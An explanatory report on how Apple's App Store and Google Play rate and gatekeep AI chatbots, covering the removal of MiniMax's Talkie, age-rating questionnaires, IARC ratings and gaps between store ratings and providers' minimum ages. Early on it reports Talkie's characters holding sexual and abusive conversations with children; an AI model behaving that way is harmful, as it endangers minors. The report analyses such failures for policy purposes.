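# App stores as gatekeepers of AI chatbot safety

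## How AI chatbots reach phones and who can refuse them

App stores distribute software to phones. Apple's App Store serves iPhones, and Google Play serves most phones outside China that run Google's Android operating system. Both stores check apps before offering them, show a minimum recommended age on each app's page, and can remove apps later. Apple and Google set the rules for this in their business terms with app makers, and the rules cover all kinds of apps. A very large number of people now use AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, as phone apps. The stores' rules have therefore become a form of safety regulation, written by companies rather than a legislature. They help determine which chatbots a 13-year-old can install and what a chatbot company must do to stay on sale.

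### One chatbot's path to the phone

Talkie is a companion chatbot, meaning it has a lasting persona and is designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that also develops AI models, launched it in 2023, and roughly 11 million people a month were using it by October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Apple removed it from the App Store worldwide that November. ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a UK-based newsroom, had gathered accounts from parents in Australia and the US who found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that Apple removed the app after the reporters asked it for comment, and that Apple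 gave sexual content as its reason. The exact day is unclear. Reuters, whose report The Express Tribune carried, put the removal in the week of 26 November, while *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) cites tracking data in which the app disappeared from all 51 of its national storefronts between 17 and 18 November.

Several other parties could have refused something before it came to that, each on different grounds.

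| Party | In Talkie's case | What it can refuse | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | MiniMax | To supply its AI model to a chatbot provider | Contract with the provider |
| Chatbot provider | SUBSUP, MiniMax's subsidiary in Singapore | To open or keep a user's account | The developer's terms, its contract with users |
| App store | Apple and Google | To list the app or an update, to keep it listed, to deal with its developer at all | Store rules, which developers accept by contract |
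| Parent | The adult who manages the child's account | A download, a purchase, or time in the app | Parental controls and, in some places, law |
| Government | China, for the Chinese version | To let a product operate, or to let it operate without conditions | Law, within its own territory |

The first of these checks could hardly have worked here, since MiniMax owns the provider. But many chatbot companies rent a model from another company, which can write conditions into the contract and cut off a customer that breaks them.

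Talkie's provider bars children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, but lets users report their own age. Both news reports give the app a higher age rating, 18+, on the App Store and on Google Play, although Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found that the American Google Play listing was still rated "Teen" after Apple removed the app. Google had not removed Talkie by late November, and the app's Google Play page showed more than 50 million downloads.

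In July 2026, China banned intimate relationships with minors on domestic companion apps and ordered companies to curb emotional dependency. The rules covered Xingye, Talkie's Chinese counterpart. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba disabled humanlike agents in their own apps. Talkie, the version for other countries, continued to operate until Apple took it down.

### What the checks consist of

In store review, a store checks each app and update before offering it to users. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. The developer must submit a finished version with its servers running, provide a demo account if the app needs a login, and describe new features specifically enough for a reviewer to find them. A reviewer can therefore hold some conversations with a chatbot, but these are little more than a sample, because the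 chatbot will produce different answers for every user. Apple's news page for developers, *Siri AI is now open to all developers* (2026), reports that in 2025 the company stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

An app's age rating is the minimum recommended age shown on its store page. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* explains that Apple calculates a rating of 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+ from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, and that the developer may choose a higher one. The rating is only advice unless a parent enforces it through parental controls, the settings that limit a child's phone. If a parent sets the limit at 13+, the phone should block a chatbot rated 16+. Apple also offers Ask to Buy, which sends a child's download request to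 the parent to approve or decline, and Screen Time, which caps hours of use.

Controls based on age ratings depend on the ratings being accurate and on the store excluding the apps it says it bans. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested this with four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. It reported in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) that the accounts could download dozens of nudify apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, even with parental controls switched on. Nudify apps are mostly image tools, but parents who want to keep a child away from companion chatbots rely on the same settings.

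All these age limits require somebody to know how old the user is. The general name for finding out is age assurance, and there are three kinds:

- Self-declaration takes the user's word for it, as Talkie does.
- Estimation infers an age from a face or from behaviour. A user might take a selfie, for instance, and software would judge whether the face probably belongs to an adult.
- Verification checks a document or something similar. An adult who creates an Apple account for a child must first confirm their own age with a credit card or a government ID, according to Thayer (2025), in *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*.

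Children can lie when asked to state their age. Age estimation will misjudge some people near the threshold, and document checks require identification that some adults lack or would rather not show. Once a store has an age on file, it can share an age range with an app without revealing the birth date, so the chatbot provider does not need to check the user's age again.

### Why the stores count as gatekeepers

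Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, argues that almost everything in the app economy goes through two companies. He quotes Brendan Carr, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who called app stores "the single choking point" of the mobile ecosystem. He adds that the stores' developer guidelines are contract terms, so a company that wants customers on phones has to accept them. Thayer is an interested party, since his organisation helped design the American laws that make app stores check ages. His claim that every service goes through one of the two stores is also too strong. In China, for example, people mostly download from stores that domestic companies run. But in most countries the App Store is still the only ordinary way for an iPhone owner to install an app, so the word "gatekeeper" seems justified, at least for apps.

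Apple's position resembles a regulator's because of the reach of its rules. The company runs 175 storefronts under one set of guidelines, and a single decision removed Talkie from every storefront that had carried it. No law in China, Utah or Texas could have done that.

Apple can also change its rules at any time. It calls the guidelines a "living document" and says that new kinds of apps may lead to new rules. It says it will reject anything "over the line", which it defines only by quoting a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". A statute that vague would probably not survive a court challenge. Apple can put a rule into effect worldwide faster than most legislatures could. On 16 November 2026 it began asking developers whether their apps include a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps that do get a minimum rating of 18+. Developers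 must answer for every app on the store by 12 January 2027, eight weeks after Apple began asking.

The worldwide rules are in effect a default that applies unless a government requires something else. Apple introduced separate ratings in Vietnam to comply with a decree there, and Brazilian regulations require an 18 rating for the same companion features.

### How much chatbot use goes through the stores

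Apple says the App Store has more than a billion users. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any earlier mobile app, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (2026).

However, people still spend more hours using chatbots on websites than in apps. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) estimates that people spent 48 billion hours in generative AI apps in 2025, and the firm's companion study, *State of Web 2026* (2026), estimates that they spent 67.8 billion on AI assistant websites. On those figures, apps had about two-fifths of the total. The comparison is rough because the app figure includes tools such as image generators and leaves out Android phones in China, while the web figure covers 56 markets. The balance is shifting towards apps. In June 2026, Sensor Tower projected 36 billion hours in generative AI apps for the first half of the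 year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. People spent about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter alone, but that total had grown by only 41 percent.

American figures point to heavier dependence on phones. Sensor Tower estimated that about 110 million people in the US, more than half of all chatbot users there, were mobile-only by the end of 2025. Reports of the estimate describe this group differently. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, a news summary, says they used chatbots exclusively through mobile apps. BusinessGhana's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025* says exclusively on mobile devices, which would include the phone's web browser. If the second wording is right, fewer than 110 million Americans get their chatbots only through an app store.

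Companion chatbots, the kind that worries child-safety advocates most, are widely used on the web. According to Sensor Tower, American visitors to Character.AI's companion chatbot website spent 12.5 hours a month there in early 2026, compared with 4.3 hours for visitors to ChatGPT's website. Janitor AI, a role-play site, was among the ten websites worldwide that gained the most user time in 2025, and app stores have no control over it or Character.AI's site.

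### Routes that avoid store review

Apple directs developers to the web if its guidelines don't suit them: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." A chatbot on a website doesn't need a store's permission and has no store rating. Talkie stayed on the web after Apple removed the app, and copies already on iPhones kept working, as Faisal notes. A parent can block a website with the phone's content filter, but has no age rating to guide that decision.

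Assistants that come with the phone are a second way to bypass app store review. Siri AI, the new conversational version of Apple's assistant, is part of the operating system, so users don't download it from a store. Apple decides its limits, and does not offer it to users under 13 or, currently, on iPhones in the EU. Google's Gemini is also available as an app, but in *State of AI 2026*, Huang (2026) credits its growth partly to strong integration with Android. Both companies judge other developers' chatbots while supplying their own, which no outside store reviews.

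Chatbots also arrive inside apps that people install for other reasons. Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus, and Walmart has one called Sparky. More than 200,000 apps now mention AI in their descriptions. App stores still have some oversight of these chatbots, because they review the host app and Apple requires developers to declare new features. But the age rating covers the app as a whole, and a parent who approves a shopping app may not be thinking about a chatbot.

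Direct installation matters mainly on Android, where a user can download an app file from a website and install it after changing a setting. iPhones allow much less. A developer can load an app onto a device with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, or share it through Ad Hoc distribution. Apple suggests both methods for apps meant for family and friends. In the EU, a developer can also offer an iPhone app to the public from its own website.

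That last option is one of several concessions Apple has made to regulators. The most important is the alternative marketplace, which Apple's *Changes to iOS in Brazil* defines as an app whose main purpose is to help people discover and get other iPhone apps. The EU and Japan had these marketplaces first. Brazil followed in June 2026, under an agreement with its competition regulator that Apple (2026) announced with evident reluctance. That same month, Apple replaced the mention of the EU and Japan in its guidelines with "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026). The new wording leaves room for more countries.

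Apple authorises each alternative marketplace, and every app must pass Notarization, a baseline review, part automated and part human, which looks for malware and checks that the app works as promised. Apple describes this as "less comprehensive" than its full review. Developers must still supply an age rating. Before the June rewording, notarised apps had to follow the App Store's rules on physical harm and on answering the rating questions honestly, but not its ban on overtly sexual material or its requirement to filter what users post. A sexually explicit companion chatbot that Apple would reject from the App Store could therefore reach an iPhone in Berlin or Tokyo, so long as it carried an honest rating.

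Apple says that such changes have already brought pornography apps to iPhones in Europe and Japan. It has a commercial reason to emphasize this, because in Brazil it takes 10 or 21 percent of digital sales in its own store but only 5 percent of those outside it. In autumn 2026 Apple extended one App Store content rule, its ban on apps that facilitate the exploitation of children, to every route it controls, including alternative distribution.

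## Giving a chatbot an age rating

Google Play requires an age rating for every app, and so does Apple on the routes to the iPhone that it controls. The developer fills in a questionnaire and software turns the answers into a rating, without anyone having to use the app first. This works tolerably for a game or a film, because its makers can describe the finished content, but a chatbot generates its content later, in reply to whatever the user types.

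### Apple's questionnaire

Developers answer Apple's questions in App Store Connect, the website where they manage their apps. Apple's *Set an app age rating* describes the steps. The developer first selects the in-app controls and capabilities that the app has, then fills in the content descriptors, which cover mature themes, medical or wellness topics, sexuality or nudity, violence, and chance-based activities such as gambling. For most of these the developer chooses a frequency, but for a few, such as gambling, the only choices are yes and no. Apple then shows a calculated rating and any different ratings for particular countries. The developer generally can't set a lower rating.

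The in-app controls are parental controls and age assurance. Ticking them does not change the rating, so a chatbot with a strict mode for teenagers and a reliable age check gets the same rating as one with neither, if the other answers match.

Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* sets out which answers lead to which rating. These are the ones most likely to matter for a chatbot:

| Rating | Answers that lead to it |
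|---|---|
| 4+ | User-generated content; messaging and chat; advertising |
| 9+ | Health or wellness topics; infrequent profanity; infrequent mature or suggestive themes |
| 13+ | Social media; infrequent medical or treatment information; infrequent sexual content or nudity; infrequent references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs |
| 16+ | Unrestricted web access; frequent medical or treatment information; frequent mature or suggestive themes |
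| 18+ | Dating and relationships; frequent sexual content or nudity; frequent references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs; frequent realistic violence |
| Unrated | Any graphic sexual content; any prolonged graphic or sadistic violence |

The answer with the highest rating sets the rating for the whole app. If users can browse the whole web inside an app, it gets at least 16+, even if everything else in it is mild. Apple won't publish an Unrated app on the App Store, though the developer may offer it through an alternative marketplace or a website.

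An app's age rating can depend on whether a type of content is "infrequent" or "frequent". Moving from infrequent to frequent raises the rating from 13+ to 16+ for medical information, and from 13+ to 18+ for sexual content. Apple gives examples of what each descriptor covers but no threshold for what counts as frequent.

Apple announced this system on 24 July 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land in *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls*. As MacRumors reported in *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025), Apple kept the 4+ and 9+ ratings, replaced 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and moved every existing app to the new scale using the answers its developer had already given. iPhones with software older than iOS 26 still show the old scale, so an app with open web access is rated 17+ on those phones and 16+ on phones with newer software.

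Apple also added required questions about controls, capabilities, medical topics and violence. In the same notice, it told developers to count AI assistants and chatbots when judging how often sensitive content appears. This applies to every app with a chatbot, so the developer of a shopping app has to consider what its assistant might say. Developers had to answer the questions by 31 January 2026. Those who missed the deadline faced an interruption in submitting updates, the only sanction Apple mentioned in the notice. An app that nobody was updating could apparently stay on sale with the rating Apple had converted from its old answers.

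### What the questions leave out

Apple defines the "Messaging and Chat" capability as users communicating directly with one another, and no other capability covers talking to an AI. The developer rates the subjects that may come up, but the fact that a child is talking to a machine does not raise the rating.

Apple's questionnaire also omits several things that worry people about companion chatbots. Apple doesn't ask whether the chatbot remembers the user, presents itself as a friend or encourages long sessions. No descriptor mentions self-harm, and the questionnaire has no counterpart to China's rule on emotional dependency.

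The one exception is the question about sexual or romantic companions, which Apple added on 16 November 2026 with a minimum rating of 18+. It belongs to the "Dating and Relationships" descriptor, which also covers dating between real people (Moon, 2026, *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps*). Developers must answer it whenever they submit an update or change their other answers, and by 12 January 2027 at the latest.

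Apple's examples include a persistent character or avatar that engages the user in such exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". Apple doesn't mention machine-generated conversation anywhere else in the definitions.

The new "Dating and Relationships" descriptor closes a fairly large gap. Apple lists "mild romantic intimacy" and "erotic or sensual dialog" as examples of sexual content or nudity, which leads to a 13+ rating if infrequent and 18+ if frequent. Before November, the developer of an AI girlfriend could decide that the romance was infrequent and get 13+. Apple's table doesn't divide the new descriptor by frequency, so a single dating or relationship feature is enough for 18+.

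Its boundary is less clear. A companion designed only for friendship falls outside it, even if a lonely 13-year-old talks to it for hours a day. So, probably, does a general assistant with no persona that will write a love letter on request. Apple's wording seems to cover an assistant with a named, voiced character that flirts when the user asks it to, but the developer may argue that the feature isn't meant for romance.

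On 9 July 2026 Apple also added questions about social media, and it began requiring answers in September. A "yes" sets a minimum rating of 13+, according to PPC Land's *Apple forces 13+ rating on apps with social feeds from September*. This affects some companion apps, because an app where users publish AI characters they have made, and others like or share them in a feed, would meet Apple's definition of social media. Apple does take account of whether the developer turns these social features off for children under 13. If so, the parent's time limit for social media won't apply to the app on those children's devices. Developers have no equivalent answer to give for a chatbot with a restricted version for children.

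### Three invented apps

Three made-up chatbots show how the table works in practice.

- The homework helper answers questions on school subjects. It has no web browser or advertising, and it declines medical and sexual questions. History lessons sometimes involve wars and crimes, so the developer declares infrequent mature or suggestive themes.
- The general assistant answers questions about anything. It often explains symptoms and treatments, and users can open any web page inside the app.
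- The romantic companion plays a boyfriend or girlfriend who remembers the user. Its conversations are sensual but never explicit.

| | Homework helper | General assistant | Romantic companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that fixes the rating | Infrequent mature or suggestive themes | Unrestricted web access, or frequent medical information | Dating and relationships |
| Most countries | 9+ | 16+ | 18+ |
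| Brazil | A12 | A16 | A18 |
| South Korea | 12+ | 15+ | 19+ |
| Australia | 9+ | 16+ | 18+ |
| Vietnam | 12+ | 16+ | 18+ |

The homework helper's rating is the least secure. Apple's "mature or suggestive themes" include war, political strife, real-world crimes, psychological trauma and moral dilemmas, which make up much of a history or literature syllabus. A developer could honestly answer that these themes come up frequently, which would raise the rating from 9+ to 16+ in most countries and from A12 to A18, or adults only, in Brazil. In Korea it would stay at 12+. Occasional explanations of how doctors treat a disease count as "infrequent medical or treatment information", which raises a 9+ rating to 13+.

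With a 9+ rating, the developer could also place the homework helper in the App Store's Kids category, which has stricter rules. Developers can't reverse that choice once Apple has approved the app.

Either the browser or the frequent medical information is enough to give the general assistant a 16+ rating. To get down to 13+, the developer would have to remove the browser and also declare the medical answers infrequent. Declaring them infrequent would also avoid a legal question. In 2026 Apple began requiring developers who declare frequent medical information to state whether their app is a regulated medical device, if they distribute it in the US, the UK or the European Economic Area. The developer may simply answer "No", but that answer has to be correct.

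On web access, Apple asks whether users can navigate to any page. This may not cover the many assistants that search the web themselves and summarise what they find, even though users can get much of the same material that way. The developer of a general assistant should probably also declare frequent mature themes, since people often ask about wars and crimes. Doing so would raise the rating to A18 in Brazil but leave it unchanged in most countries.

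The romantic companion is rated for adults everywhere, including Korea, where the top rating is 19+. If its conversations became explicit, the app would be Unrated and Apple wouldn't publish it. If the developer removed the romance and sensual talk but kept the friendship, the answer that determines its adult rating would no longer apply. A friendly companion that only gave advice on sleep and exercise would be rated 9+.

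Governments cause most of the regional differences, and they can change an app's rating even if the app hasn't changed. Apple introduced the Vietnamese ratings on 18 June 2026. On the same day it abolished the 15+ rating in Australia, so an assistant with open web access went from 15+ to 16+ there. In October it moved infrequent mature themes in Korea from "All" to 12+, which would have raised the homework helper's rating. Apple announced the Korean change for games and entertainment apps, but its current table applies the Korean ratings to all apps.

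Brazil's scale is the most unusual of the four. Advertising alone raises an app's rating to A12 there, while elsewhere an app with advertising can still be rated 4+. Developers who think their Brazilian rating is too high can ask the country's Ministry of Justice and Public Security for an official one, which Apple then displays instead of its own.

### Google Play and the International Age Rating Coalition

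Google leaves the rating to outside bodies. Developers fill in one questionnaire in Play Console, Google's equivalent of App Store Connect, and the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) converts the answers into ratings for different parts of the world. National and regional rating authorities, most of them known for rating video games, share the questionnaire through IARC.

Under Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both*, the developer gives an email address, chooses a category for the app, answers the questions and reviews the calculated ratings before submitting them. According to IARC, the developer also receives a certificate number and can use it on other participating stores instead of answering the questions again. Apple's App Store does not participate.

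Each authority applies its own logic to the same answers:

- The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) covers the US, Canada and much of Latin America. Its ratings run from Everyone through Everyone 10+, Teen and Mature 17+ to Adults Only.
- Pan European Game Information (PEGI) covers most of Europe and some of the Middle East, with ratings of 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18.
- Germany and Brazil have their own authorities, USK and ClassInd.
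- Australia's and Korea's authorities rate only games. A chatbot in Australia gets IARC's generic rating, and in Korea it gets a rating on Google's own scale.
- Countries without a participating authority, Vietnam among them, also use the generic rating.

Google doesn't publish a table like Apple's that links each answer to a rating, so the three invented apps' ratings can only be estimated from the rating authorities' descriptions of each category. The homework helper would probably be rated Everyone or Everyone 10+ in the US.

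The general assistant could well get a lower rating than on the App Store. The descriptions cover violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling, but not medical advice. Web access is one of IARC's interactive elements, which are notices that an app lets users reach the internet, buy things, share their location or interact with each other. ESRB's *Ratings Guide* states that these elements don't influence the rating. Both of the answers that bring the assistant to 16+ on the App Store may therefore have no effect on its American rating on Google Play. Teen seems a plausible result if the developer reports some strong language and suggestive themes.

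Ratings differ most for the romantic companion. ESRB allows suggestive themes in a Teen app but rates sexual content Mature 17+. USK rates apps with an erotic or sexual focus 16. ClassInd, the Brazilian authority, allows sexual dialogue at 12. In Brazil, the same companion could be rated 12 on Google Play and A18 on Apple's store, unless Google applies a separate local rule.

None of these authorities appears to have made generative AI a separate rating category. IARC's list of interactive elements includes interaction between users but not conversation with an AI. PEGI (2026) recently took its first major step beyond rating content, adding criteria for spending, paid random items, pressure to return and unrestricted communication. It applied them to newly submitted games from 1 June 2026, and they are gradually reaching app stores through version 11 of the IARC questionnaire. PEGI's "play-by-appointment"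 heading covers rewards for logging in every day and the loss of things a player has already earned. A companion chatbot could use the same techniques, so this heading is closer to the worry about dependency than anything in Apple's questionnaire. But PEGI wrote the criteria for games, and its briefing on them doesn't mention generative AI.

PEGI has one label that would suit a chatbot, "Parental guidance recommended". It replaces the age rating for apps whose content nobody can classify beforehand, because users choose from a wide and changing range. Google gives the example of a streaming app. The label reflects the difficulty of rating such apps, but it does little to help a parent decide whether a 12-year-old should have one.

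Google regulates generative AI mainly through rules on what apps may do, which are separate from its age ratings. Its *AI-Generated Content* policy expressly covers chatbots when conversation is a central feature of the app, and developers must comply with it whatever the app's rating. Its *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality* policy requires some apps to block minors altogether, including those for real-money gambling and those whose core purpose is matchmaking or dating. Google extended this policy to anonymous and random chat apps from 26 August 2026. Apple has put AI romance in the same category as dating, but Google's list has no equivalent entry for AI partners.

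Google also warns users that a rating describes how mature an app's content is, not whether the developer designed it for a particular age. But in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland, Australia, Brazil and Singapore, Google stops users it has determined to be minors from getting 18+ apps, and filters mature apps out of their search results. A 16-year-old identified as a minor there could install the romantic companion if it were rated 16, but not if it were rated 18.

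### Rating what the model has not yet written

Both systems ask the developer to describe the app's content. A game developer can count the fight scenes in the script, but a chatbot developer can only estimate what the model will write, because that depends on what users will ask.

Even with good data, developers wouldn't know how to answer, because Apple hasn't told them whether to count replies, conversations or users. Suppose one in 200 of the general assistant's replies contains medical advice. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would see such a reply about once a week, which sounds infrequent. With a million users like that, the app would give medical advice 150,000 times a day. Users who talk about little except their illness would get it far more often than the average user.

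A sensible developer might run a large set of test questions through the chatbot, including ones a teenager would ask, and keep the results in case Apple or a regulator asks what the age rating was based on. But the results hold only for the model and instructions that were tested. Most chatbots run on the provider's servers, so the provider can replace the model without changing the app. A new model might discuss drugs more freely, or carry on a sexual role-play that the old one refused.

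The rating procedures are poorly suited to chatbots whose models can change without an app update. In *Cannot Update Age Rating*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an App Store Connect engineer told a developer that they could update the age rating when submitting a new version of the app. A provider that changes only the model would therefore have to produce a new version to correct its answers to the age-rating questionnaire. Google requires a new questionnaire whenever a change to content or features affects the answers. That appears to include a change of model, but only the provider is in a position to notice one.

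Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, has published the best figures on how developers answer. PPC Land reports that the firm collected store data in 2026 on 4,346 AI character and companion apps, 2,882 on the App Store and 1,464 on Google Play. About 60 percent had ratings that left them open to minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play and 12+ or lower on Apple's old scale. On the App Store, 1,058 were rated 4+, including one called ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend.

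The firm worked from store listings and did not converse with all these apps. A name like that one is strong evidence of a wrong rating, but not proof. The figures also predate Apple's companion descriptor, which should move many of these apps to 18+ by mid-January if their developers answer honestly.

Deepsee.io also found that 252 of the apps on the App Store had changed rating, 132 of them to a lower one, and that 57 had dropped straight from 17+ to 4+. PPC Land takes such drops as a sign that developers' incentives, rather than the content, drive the ratings. That may often be true, but some drops have a more innocent explanation. On the old scale, open web access alone made an app 17+. If a developer removed the browser and had declared nothing else, the app would drop straight to 4+.

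The same caution applies to the comparison between stores. Of 306 apps on both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on the App Store, while only four were the other way round. This lopsided result is roughly what one would expect even if developers gave both stores truthful and consistent answers, because Apple counts web access and medical information towards the rating and the American authority apparently doesn't. PPC Land concludes instead that developers describe the same product differently to each store, and some surely do.

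### Who checks the answers

Apple's reviewers can challenge an app's age rating on the App Store. In *App is rejected because of gambling related content*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer described an app that let users predict football scores for points, with no money involved. Apple had approved more than 50 releases of the app before it rejected an update under guideline 2.3.6, its rule on age ratings. The reviewer required a "yes" to the gambling question because the app offered predictions related to real-money gambling. A "yes" means an 18+ rating, though Apple's published definition of gambling covers only betting or wagering.

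This is one developer's account, but it suggests that reviewers look at the answers, that they may read a descriptor more broadly than its published definition, and that past approvals give little protection. The reviewer could see the football predictions on the screen, but to learn how often a chatbot gives medical advice, a reviewer would have to hold hundreds of conversations or ask the developer.

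On Google Play, the rating authorities mostly check ratings after they are issued. *Letter to Google re app age limits* (2026), from the office of US Senator Jon Ossoff, quotes IARC's statement that it issues ratings immediately once a developer completes the questionnaire. The authorities then monitor ratings and can change them. They can also refuse to classify an app, in which case Google removes it in that authority's territory. Developers can appeal to the authority. In the letter, dated 30 July 2026, Ossoff's office asked Google to explain how it approves these ratings and how far it relies on developers' self-reporting.

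Some governments check Apple's ratings too. If Korea's game rating committee issues a rating that differs from Apple's, the developer must adopt it and submit a new version of the app. Australia's regulator can notify Apple that an app doesn't meet its guidelines.

Apple tells developers in guideline 2.3.6 to answer its age-rating questions honestly so that parental controls work properly. It warns that a wrong rating could surprise customers or lead to an inquiry by government regulators. The guideline sets no penalty, but Apple says elsewhere in its guidelines that if developers try to trick the review process, it will remove their apps and expel them from its developer programme. Google may reject an update, or suspend or remove the app, if a developer misrepresents an app's content. Some American state laws add legal penalties.

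These sanctions are easiest to apply to an outright lie, such as when the maker of an AI girlfriend answers "no" to the companion question. Showing that a developer was dishonest in answering "infrequent" for a chatbot's medical advice would be much harder, because Apple has never defined the word.

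## Where store ratings and developers' own age terms disagree

Chatbot providers set a minimum age in their own terms, and neither Apple nor Google calculates its store rating from that number. One app can therefore have three age limits: Apple's, Google's and the provider's. The table lists these limits for seven well-known chatbots, with the month each limit applied where that is certain. Blank cells mark unconfirmed values.

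| Chatbot | App Store rating | Google Play rating (US) | Provider's minimum age | Parental consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13+ (June 2026) | Teen (January 2026) | 13 (August 2026) | |
| Claude | 18+ (June 2026) | Teen (June 2026) | 18 (March 2026) | Not applicable |
| Gemini | 13+ (June 2026) | | | |
| Grok | 16+ (July 2026) | Teen (July 2026) | 13 | Required from 13 to 17 |
| Meta AI | | | 13 | |
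| Character.AI | 18+ (May 2026) | Teen (May 2026) | 13, or 16 in the EU | |
| Replika | 18+ (April 2026) | Teen | | |

Every confirmed chatbot rating on Google Play is Teen. The store's *ChatGPT* and *Character AI* pages both show it. Protect Young Eyes, an American group that advises parents about apps, reports the same rating in its review *Grok* for the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and also reports it for Replika, a companion chatbot. A parent who sets an Android phone to allow Teen apps therefore lets in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Character.AI and Replika, and a stricter setting blocks all five.

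An iPhone with a 13+ limit allows ChatGPT but blocks Grok, which Apple rates 16+, and the other three apps, which it rates 18+.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says Grok users aged 13 to 17 need consent from a parent or guardian. Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents, gives Character.AI's minimum age as 13, or 16 in the EU. OpenAI allows 13-year-olds to use ChatGPT and began offering them a version with stronger safeguards on 18 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

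The store rating may not matter much for Meta AI. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, an assessment by an American non-profit that reviews media for families, points out that teenagers who use Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook already have the chatbot in those apps, alongside their friends. A limit on the separate Meta AI app wouldn't remove the chatbot from the other three.

### When the rating is lower than the terms

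If an app's store rating is lower than the provider's minimum age, parental controls will allow users whom the provider's terms exclude. Claude on Google Play is the clearest case. Its developer, Anthropic, accepts only adults, but Google Play's *Claude by Anthropic* page rates the app Teen. A parent who trusts those controls would reasonably conclude that Claude is meant for teenagers.

Access after download depends on the provider's own checks. When Common Sense Media (2026) examined Claude in March with test accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, Anthropic was relying on people to report their own age, so a 15-year-old could get in by lying. In some American states, the store now notifies the app when an account holder is under 18. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the mobile app then blocks the user from creating an account or signing in. The teenager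 can still install Claude from Google Play, but it won't open.

A minor who gets into a chatbot restricted to adults probably receives the same product as adults. Providers that bar teenagers have much less reason to build a version for them than providers that accept them, such as OpenAI, which has built one. The minor also risks losing the account. On Claude's App Store page, one angry reviewer describes losing months of work after Anthropic deleted an account on the ground that its owner was a child. The reviewer seems to have believed that the minimum age was 13. The complaint is anonymous, and the App Store did show an adult rating, but Google Play's Teen rating can only add to such confusion.

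Replika is probably another example. Protect Young Eyes says the app sells romantic and sexual role-play in its paid version. It calls Replika's store ratings misleading and warns parents who use Family Link, Google's parental controls, to choose their age limits carefully. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, says Replika isn't suitable for anyone under 18 and tells parents to block it by choosing an age rating in the store's settings. An American parent who followed that advice and chose Teen would leave Replika available.

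Google's automatic protections don't resolve the mismatch between store ratings and developers' age terms. Google blocks minors from 18+ apps only in certain regions, which don't include the US, and it doesn't block apps with lower ratings even there. In Britain, Internet Matters found Character.AI on Google Play labelled "Parental Guidance", which doesn't specify an age for Google to enforce.

### When the rating is higher than the terms

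When an app's store rating is higher than the provider's minimum age, parental controls block users whom the provider's terms allow. Grok, for example, is rated 16+ on the App Store. xAI accepts a 14-year-old who has a parent's consent, but an iPhone with a 13+ limit won't install the app. The parent has to make an exception or raise the limit to 16+, and raising it also allows every other 16+ app, including those with open web access.

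The stated age limits differ more for Character.AI, whose terms admit users from 13 while the App Store rates it 18+. But the provider no longer lets minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Internet Matters says they can only watch videos and scenes, and that anyone who wants to chat must prove their age with a selfie or, if that fails, an ID. Apple's rating suits the adult version but also blocks the much tamer version for minors. Google rates the app Teen, which is appropriate for the minors' version provided that the selfie check works.

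The App Store shows only one age rating for an app in each country, although a chatbot provider can offer different products to users of different ages. Apple deals with this by adding a sentence to some store pages. On the *ChatGPT* page, it says that some content "may be rated higher" and that the developer manages access to it through in-app controls. OpenAI declares two such controls, age assurance and parental controls. Whether the 13+ rating is right for a 13-year-old therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI identifies users of that age. The same sentence appears on the pages for Claude, Character.AI and Replika, even though these apps are already rated 18+, the highest rating Apple allows in the App Store.

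Blocking a teenager who could have used the app is usually the less serious mistake. But if the age limit repeatedly blocks apps that children are entitled to use, their parents may raise it or switch it off. The teenager may also open the chatbot's website instead.

### Why the two ages differ

Store ratings describe content, as Google tells users. Providers choose their minimum ages for other reasons, most commonly privacy law.

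In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Most online services avoid having to get consent by refusing younger children. The EU's data protection law sets the equivalent age at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13, which would explain why Character.AI has two minimum ages. These thresholds are about data collection, not what a chatbot might say. A chatbot that discussed only dinosaurs would raise the same privacy problem as any other if it kept a record of each child's questions.

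Liability is another reason for an adults-only rule. Minors can usually back out of contracts, so a provider can't be sure of holding a 15-year-old to its terms. The rule also gives the provider an argument if a child comes to harm, though a court might give it little weight if nobody enforced the rule.

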